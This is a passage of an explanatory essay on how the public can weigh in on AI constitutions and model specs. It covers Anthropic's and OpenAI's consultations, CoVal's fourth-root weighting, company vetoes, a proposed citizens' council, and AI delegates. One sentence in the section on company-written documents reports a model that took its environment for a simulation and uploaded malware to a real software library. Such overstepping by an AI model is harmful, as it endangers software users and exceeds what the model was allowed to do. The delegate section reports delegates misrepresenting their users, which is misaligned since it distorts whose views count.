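4. They ranked these by group-aware consensus and went down the list until they had 95 distinct ideas.
5. They merged similar statements and reworded each one as an instruction to choose the response that best fits it.

The researchers chose 95 statements because Anthropic's own constitution contained 95 ideas, and they wanted a document of similar length so that their training method would work as usual. This put the cut-off at a consensus score of 0.723. The score multiplies the agreement rates in the two opinion groups that Polis identified, so a statement could pass with about 85% agreement in each. A statement with 95% in one group and 70% in the other would score 0.665 and fail.

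A statement just above the cut-off had as much weight as one with a score of 0.96, and a statement just below it had none. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues mention an alternative: keeping every statement and drawing higher-scoring ones more often during training. They did merge duplicate statements, which would otherwise have given the repeated ideas extra weight. By contrast, Anthropic's constitution uses the word "harmless" six times.

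The researchers also gave some statements zero weight by removing those they judged irrelevant. For example, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to report anything. That was a sensible reason at the time, but the participants never learned how popular the idea was.

About half the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in the company's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described what the AI should do than what it should avoid. To see whether these differences mattered, the researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did about equally well on tests of mathematics and general knowledge, and people who talked with them found them about equally helpful. The model trained on the public's constitution relied less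 on stereotypes in all nine categories of a bias test, which included age, disability and religion.

On OpinionQA, the public's model matched Americans' opinions slightly less well than the company's did, by 2 to 3 percentage points in every political group. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public's model declined to give an opinion more often. If so, the lower match is not a failure, because a representative group of Americans asked for an impartial assistant, which doesn't answer survey questions as Americans do. A developer therefore can't judge how much weight the public had by checking whether the model shares the public's opinions.

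The 1,002 participants had a narrower influence than the phrase "public constitution" suggests. Both models learned helpfulness from the same human preference data, which the participants did not help create. The constitution also didn't rank its principles, so the model had to resolve conflicts between them. The researchers had no direct measure of whether either model followed its constitution.

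### OpenAI's survey and the changes it refused

OpenAI tried a different method in its 2025 survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and everyone had to be able to read English. OpenAI had already used pilot studies with around 1,000 people to inform some changes to an earlier version of its Model Spec, but it wrote that those studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

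Without reading the Spec, participants ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 requests and explained their choices. A reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, then ranked the same answers by applying the Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. They disagreed most on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

An average agreement of 80% with the Spec could mean that everyone disagrees with it on a fifth of the questions, or that a fifth of the people disagree with it on all of them. The figure also depends on how the model interpreted the Spec. OpenAI points out that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced its interpretation, which could make the Spec look closer to people's views than its wording is.

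OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals in two ways. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, drafted changes and tested which raised agreement with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether people's written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, for example, that participants would want the assistant to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, but one researcher can't read a million people's responses.

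Every proposal then went through internal review. One that passed concerned political persuasion. According to OpenAI's table of changes, as reproduced by the company OwnYourAI, the new wording allows political content for a broad audience on any topic, party or politician, as long as it doesn't exploit the characteristics of particular people or groups.

OpenAI did not adopt two proposals that were popular with participants, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI collective alignment Model Spec update survey input from 1,000 global participants*. It refused to allow political content tailored to particular people because of the risk of individualised targeting on a large scale, and it deferred allowing erotica for consenting adults until it had done more research and product work.

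There was a good reason for the first refusal. Participants saw one request at a time, and a persuasive letter to one voter may look harmless even though a million of them, each written to suit its reader, could affect an election. But a developer that knows something its contributors don't can tell them and ask again, and OpenAI acknowledges that it never showed participants the final proposals. If they had still supported tailored content after hearing about the risk, the company would have had to say openly that it was overruling them.

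### CoVal and the fourth root

The same survey also produced an explicit weighting formula. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at OpenAI, reports that participants ranked answers and also rated criteria for a good answer. For each request, they rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could write and rate their own. Nobody else saw the criteria they wrote.

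After cleaning, the full dataset had 986 requests and about 15,000 criteria. An answer's score is the sum of the contributions of the criteria it meets, divided by the highest achievable score. Each criterion contributes

mean rating × n^(1/4)

where n is the number of people who rated it. Sixteen raters therefore give a criterion twice the weight that one rater gives it. Since the mean is the sum of the ratings divided by n, the contribution also equals the sum of the ratings times n^(−3/4). The last column of the table uses this to show how much each person's rating counts.

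| People who rated the criterion | Multiplier for the mean rating | Weight of each person's rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 16 | 2 | 0.125 |
| 81 | 3 | 0.037 |

CoVal multiplies a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. This is a compromise between adding up the ratings, which counts every rater in full, and averaging them, which ignores the number of raters. Suppose one participant writes "Mention the risks first" and rates it 10, while sixteen people give the ready-made criterion "Stay neutral" an average of 4. The first criterion contributes 10 and the second 8, so one person outweighs sixteen. The sum would give 10 and 64, and the average would give 10 and 4.

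The rule keeps unusual concerns from disappearing, but it favours people who write their own criteria. If fifteen others had seen "Mention the risks first" and rated it 0, its mean rating would have been 0.625 and its contribution 1.25 instead of 10. People can also gain influence by repeating one another. If four people each write the same criterion and rate it 10, they contribute 40 in total, but they would contribute only about 14 if they all rated one shared criterion at 10.

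CoVal-core, a shorter version of the dataset, avoids these problems. It merges similar criteria, keeps up to four highly rated ones that don't conflict, and scores an answer by the share of those criteria it meets. But CoVal-core usually drops a minority's criterion that conflicts with a more popular one, and Hitzig and colleagues warn that this version "often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives" among the participants.

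To test the scores, the researchers asked 982 people, including 297 who had not taken part before, to rank new sets of answers to 140 of the requests. People preferred the higher-scoring answer in a little over 60% of individual comparisons, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. When the researchers combined everyone's rankings for each request, the full version matched the combined order on 75% of pairs and CoVal-core on 76%. In this test, the full version's fourth root and thousands of ratings made it no more accurate than counting up to four criteria. The two versions ordered about 90% of pairs the same way, so the test provides little evidence about which is fairer when they disagree.

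Hitzig and colleagues present CoVal as a tool for diagnosis and research. They caution that training a model to maximise the score could encourage answers that meet the criteria only superficially, and they recommend reporting results for subgroups and under other weightings. Because the criteria are public, an outsider can remove one and see whether the ranking of two models changes, which isn't possible with a company's private preference data.

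### Documents that companies write

AI companies still write the rulebooks. Anthropic published an 84-page constitution for its assistant Claude in January 2026, and Microsoft published a "humanist AI code of conduct" in September. The Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic consulted more than a dozen outside reviewers, including two people who teach at Harvard Law School, a California judge and a Vatican official. One reviewer, Jonathan Zittrain, said Anthropic had openly acknowledged that its document is not a constitution "flowing from the governed".

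Reviewers like these may have a good deal of influence, because a company may rewrite a passage that one of them finds confused. But nobody assigns their judgments a numerical weight, and nobody can work out how the text would have differed with other reviewers. Members of the public have even less influence. They can criticise the document or switch to another assistant, but switching gives the most influence to whoever spends the most.

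Switching to another company's assistant does change the values a user gets. The Harvard Gazette notes that Microsoft rejects the idea of welfare or legal personhood for AI in its code, while Anthropic says it is deeply uncertain about Claude's moral status. The public may well be divided on these questions, but each company has picked one position for all its users. People affected by someone else's assistant, such as tenants whose landlord uses one, can't switch it.

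A contributor's weight in drafting the constitution would also matter only to the extent that the model follows it. Neerav Kingsland of the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's in-house think tank, told a Harvard audience that he would not claim Claude follows the constitution every time. In one case, a model that misidentified its environment as a simulation uploaded malware to a real software library.

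### The argument over the final say

Developers' reasons for keeping the final say include safety and law. Contributors who judge single answers can't see risks that arise only at scale or that a company can't describe in public, such as a new method of misuse. A company also remains legally responsible for what it sells, even if a majority asked for it. For example, CoVal includes a request from a manager who wants to avoid hiring women without getting sued, and no vote by contributors could make it lawful to help with that.

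The third is coherence, because a rulebook that combines people's views one rule at a time can contradict itself. On a request about polygyny in rural Senegal, some CoVal participants wanted no religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and others wanted the answer to explain the Islamic context. An assistant can't do both, so someone has to edit the rulebook.

But a company has interests of its own. OpenAI says its review weighed participants' preferences alongside safety policy, practical constraints and product changes already under way. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company rejected a preference on safety or commercial grounds. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) argues that whoever shapes a model's constitution shapes the model, and that this power now sits with a small number of private actors without formal democratic oversight.

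Penrose's measure of voting power, the chance of deciding the outcome, can be used to measure the power of a veto. Suppose 1,001 participants vote on a change, which needs the approval of both a majority and the company. If everyone decides as if by tossing a coin, the company decides the outcome whenever the majority is in favour, which is half the time. A participant decides it only if the other 1,000 split evenly and the company agrees, which happens about 1.3% of the time. With a million participants, each person's chance falls to 0.04%, but the company's is still a half. Consulting more people therefore improves the estimate of public opinion but doesn't reduce the company's power.

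A veto can only block changes, but OpenAI also chose the requests and drafted the proposals, so this calculation understates its power.

The public seems to want more of a say. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports on a September poll of 1,502 registered US voters, in which supporters of both main parties agreed that the public should decide the future of AI rather than Silicon Valley billionaires. The poll is weak evidence for any particular arrangement. It came from a new organisation whose founder, Alex Bores, had been a target of the AI industry when he ran for Congress, and few people would choose billionaires over the public. The same voters ranked AI last among 13 issues they care about, so many of them may not want to spend much time on it.

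The developers' arguments support a limited veto better than full control. Safety and law are reasons to rule out some options before anyone votes, and coherence is a reason to let an editor resolve contradictions and then ask people to approve the result. None of the three is a reason for a company to decide alone whether an assistant discourages adults from fasting. A company could publish every popular proposal it refuses, with the level of support and the reason for refusing, and let an independent body review the refusal. If the reason is too dangerous to publish, the company could give it to the reviewers in private.

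OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes public feedback as a way to help keep humanity in control of how AI behaves. OpenAI currently decides what to do with that feedback. The description would be fair if the public could sometimes overrule the company.

### A council of randomly chosen citizens

Frazier proposes giving the choice to a People's AI Constitution Council instead of the companies. Its members would be 100 randomly selected Americans, representative of the country, who would serve for two years after three months of training. They would select three constitutions from candidates submitted by AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who had gathered 100,000 signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, would assess how models trained on each candidate behave and could ask the Council to reconsider when capabilities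 change.

Companies could ignore the Council, but the federal government would buy only models trained on one of the Council's three constitutions. Frazier expects few companies to give up federal contracts and thinks other large customers would come to prefer the same standard.

The proposal handles parts of the regress well. Random selection gives people an equal chance of serving, so they have equal weight before the draw. Each new Council can keep, amend or replace the scheme the last one chose, and its members don't owe their seats to that scheme.

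A hundred people are a small sample, though. If 55% of the public prefers one constitution to another, that constitution would fail to win a majority on a simple random council about 18% of the time. A group that makes up 2% of the population would have no members on about one council in eight. Matching the council to the census would only partly help.

The voting rule would matter too. If each member could vote for three constitutions and the three with the most votes won, 51 members could choose all three. Under a proportional rule such as the single transferable vote, any 26 members could secure a place for a constitution by ranking it first. But the companies would then choose among the three, and they might all pick the one that cost them least.

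Whoever prepares the choice would have much of the influence. Experts from government and industry would compile the training material, and companies would supply some of the candidate documents. A council that can only choose among documents cannot combine the best parts of two. People in other countries would use the same models but could not serve on the council, the same problem as in the landlords' forum on a larger scale.

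### AI delegates that deliberate for people

Citizens' councils involve few people and take a lot of their time. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI delegates could let many more people take part. A delegate interviews a person about a topic and then argues for that person's views in a discussion with other delegates, while another AI drafts the group's policy.

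The researchers, from the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, first ran 1,000 discussions among delegates of simulated people, who had to agree on a written policy for governing swarms of AI agents. The delegates agreed so quickly that every discussion ended at the earliest possible round. To get real disagreement, the researchers made them divide a fixed budget among four priorities. Agreement on a constitution could hide similar disagreement. The 1,002 Americans largely agreed on how an AI should behave, but they never had to decide how much of one principle to give up for another.

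In the main study, 746 Americans each tried three procedures for setting such a budget:

| Procedure | Average satisfaction, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Joining a discussion with four AI agents | 7.6 |
| Sending a delegate after an interview | 6.9 |
| Giving an interview to one AI that writes the policy | 6.1 |

On a longer questionnaire, delegates closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and taking part directly, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness, but on the ten-point scale in the table they closed only about half. Some people struggled to keep up with the live discussion, while others felt they had lost control or that their delegate had given in too easily. The other agents in the discussions represented invented people, so the study doesn't show how real people with conflicting interests would feel about losing to one another's delegates.

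The most important result for weights comes from a separate set of 5,947 simulated discussions. Each delegate sent one message per round, which looks like equal weight. The researchers randomly varied the delegates' instructions and measured how close the final budget came to what each simulated person wanted:

similarity = 100 − half the sum of the absolute differences

If a person wants to split the budget 40, 30, 20 and 10 across four priorities, and the group settles on 25 for each, the differences add up to 40 and the similarity is 80.

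People got closer to their preferred budget if they told their delegate to write longer messages, to be less cooperative or to state their preferences in numbers. Exaggerating the numbers also helped, but less than stating them honestly. Delegates had more influence if they spoke later or if they ran on Claude Opus 5 rather than one of four other models. Arguing with logic rather than personal stories made no significant difference.

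Delegates with equal speaking rights can have unequal influence, and people who know how to instruct them, or can pay for a better model, gain an advantage. People also have an incentive to use stubborn delegates, because participants with less cooperative delegates were keener on using delegates instead of joining the discussion. If everyone did this, the advantage might cancel out and agreement would become harder. Anthis and colleagues suggest giving each delegate a fixed speaking budget, but have not tested it. In their survey, 80% of participants were at least moderately worried that people would manipulate such a system.

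A delegate can also misrepresent the person it speaks for. In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) studied a public platform where delegates join discussions by themselves, using what they remember about their users. Opinions that delegates wrote from memory had an average similarity of 0.745 to others in the same discussion (1 means identical), compared with 0.649 when the delegate first interviewed its user on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. The comparison includes only 33 opinions from interviews, and people who agree to an interview may have more distinctive views. Still, longer records about a user didn't make the opinions more distinctive, and neither did letting people bring delegates from outside the platform.

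Low and colleagues suspect that the delegates were falling back on the underlying model's tendencies. That would shift weight from the public to whoever trained the model. Suppose 40 of 100 people prefer answer A, and 30 of the 100 delegates, chosen at random, fall back on the model's preference for A. The other 70 delegates give A 28 votes, so A wins 58 to 42, even though every person has one delegate with one vote.

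Habermolt lets users edit anything a delegate has written for them, and the group's conclusion changes to match. It also emails each user weekly about the recent action that an AI judge considers most likely to misrepresent them. Users who never open the email leave the delegate's version in place, and they are probably the busy people delegates are supposed to help.
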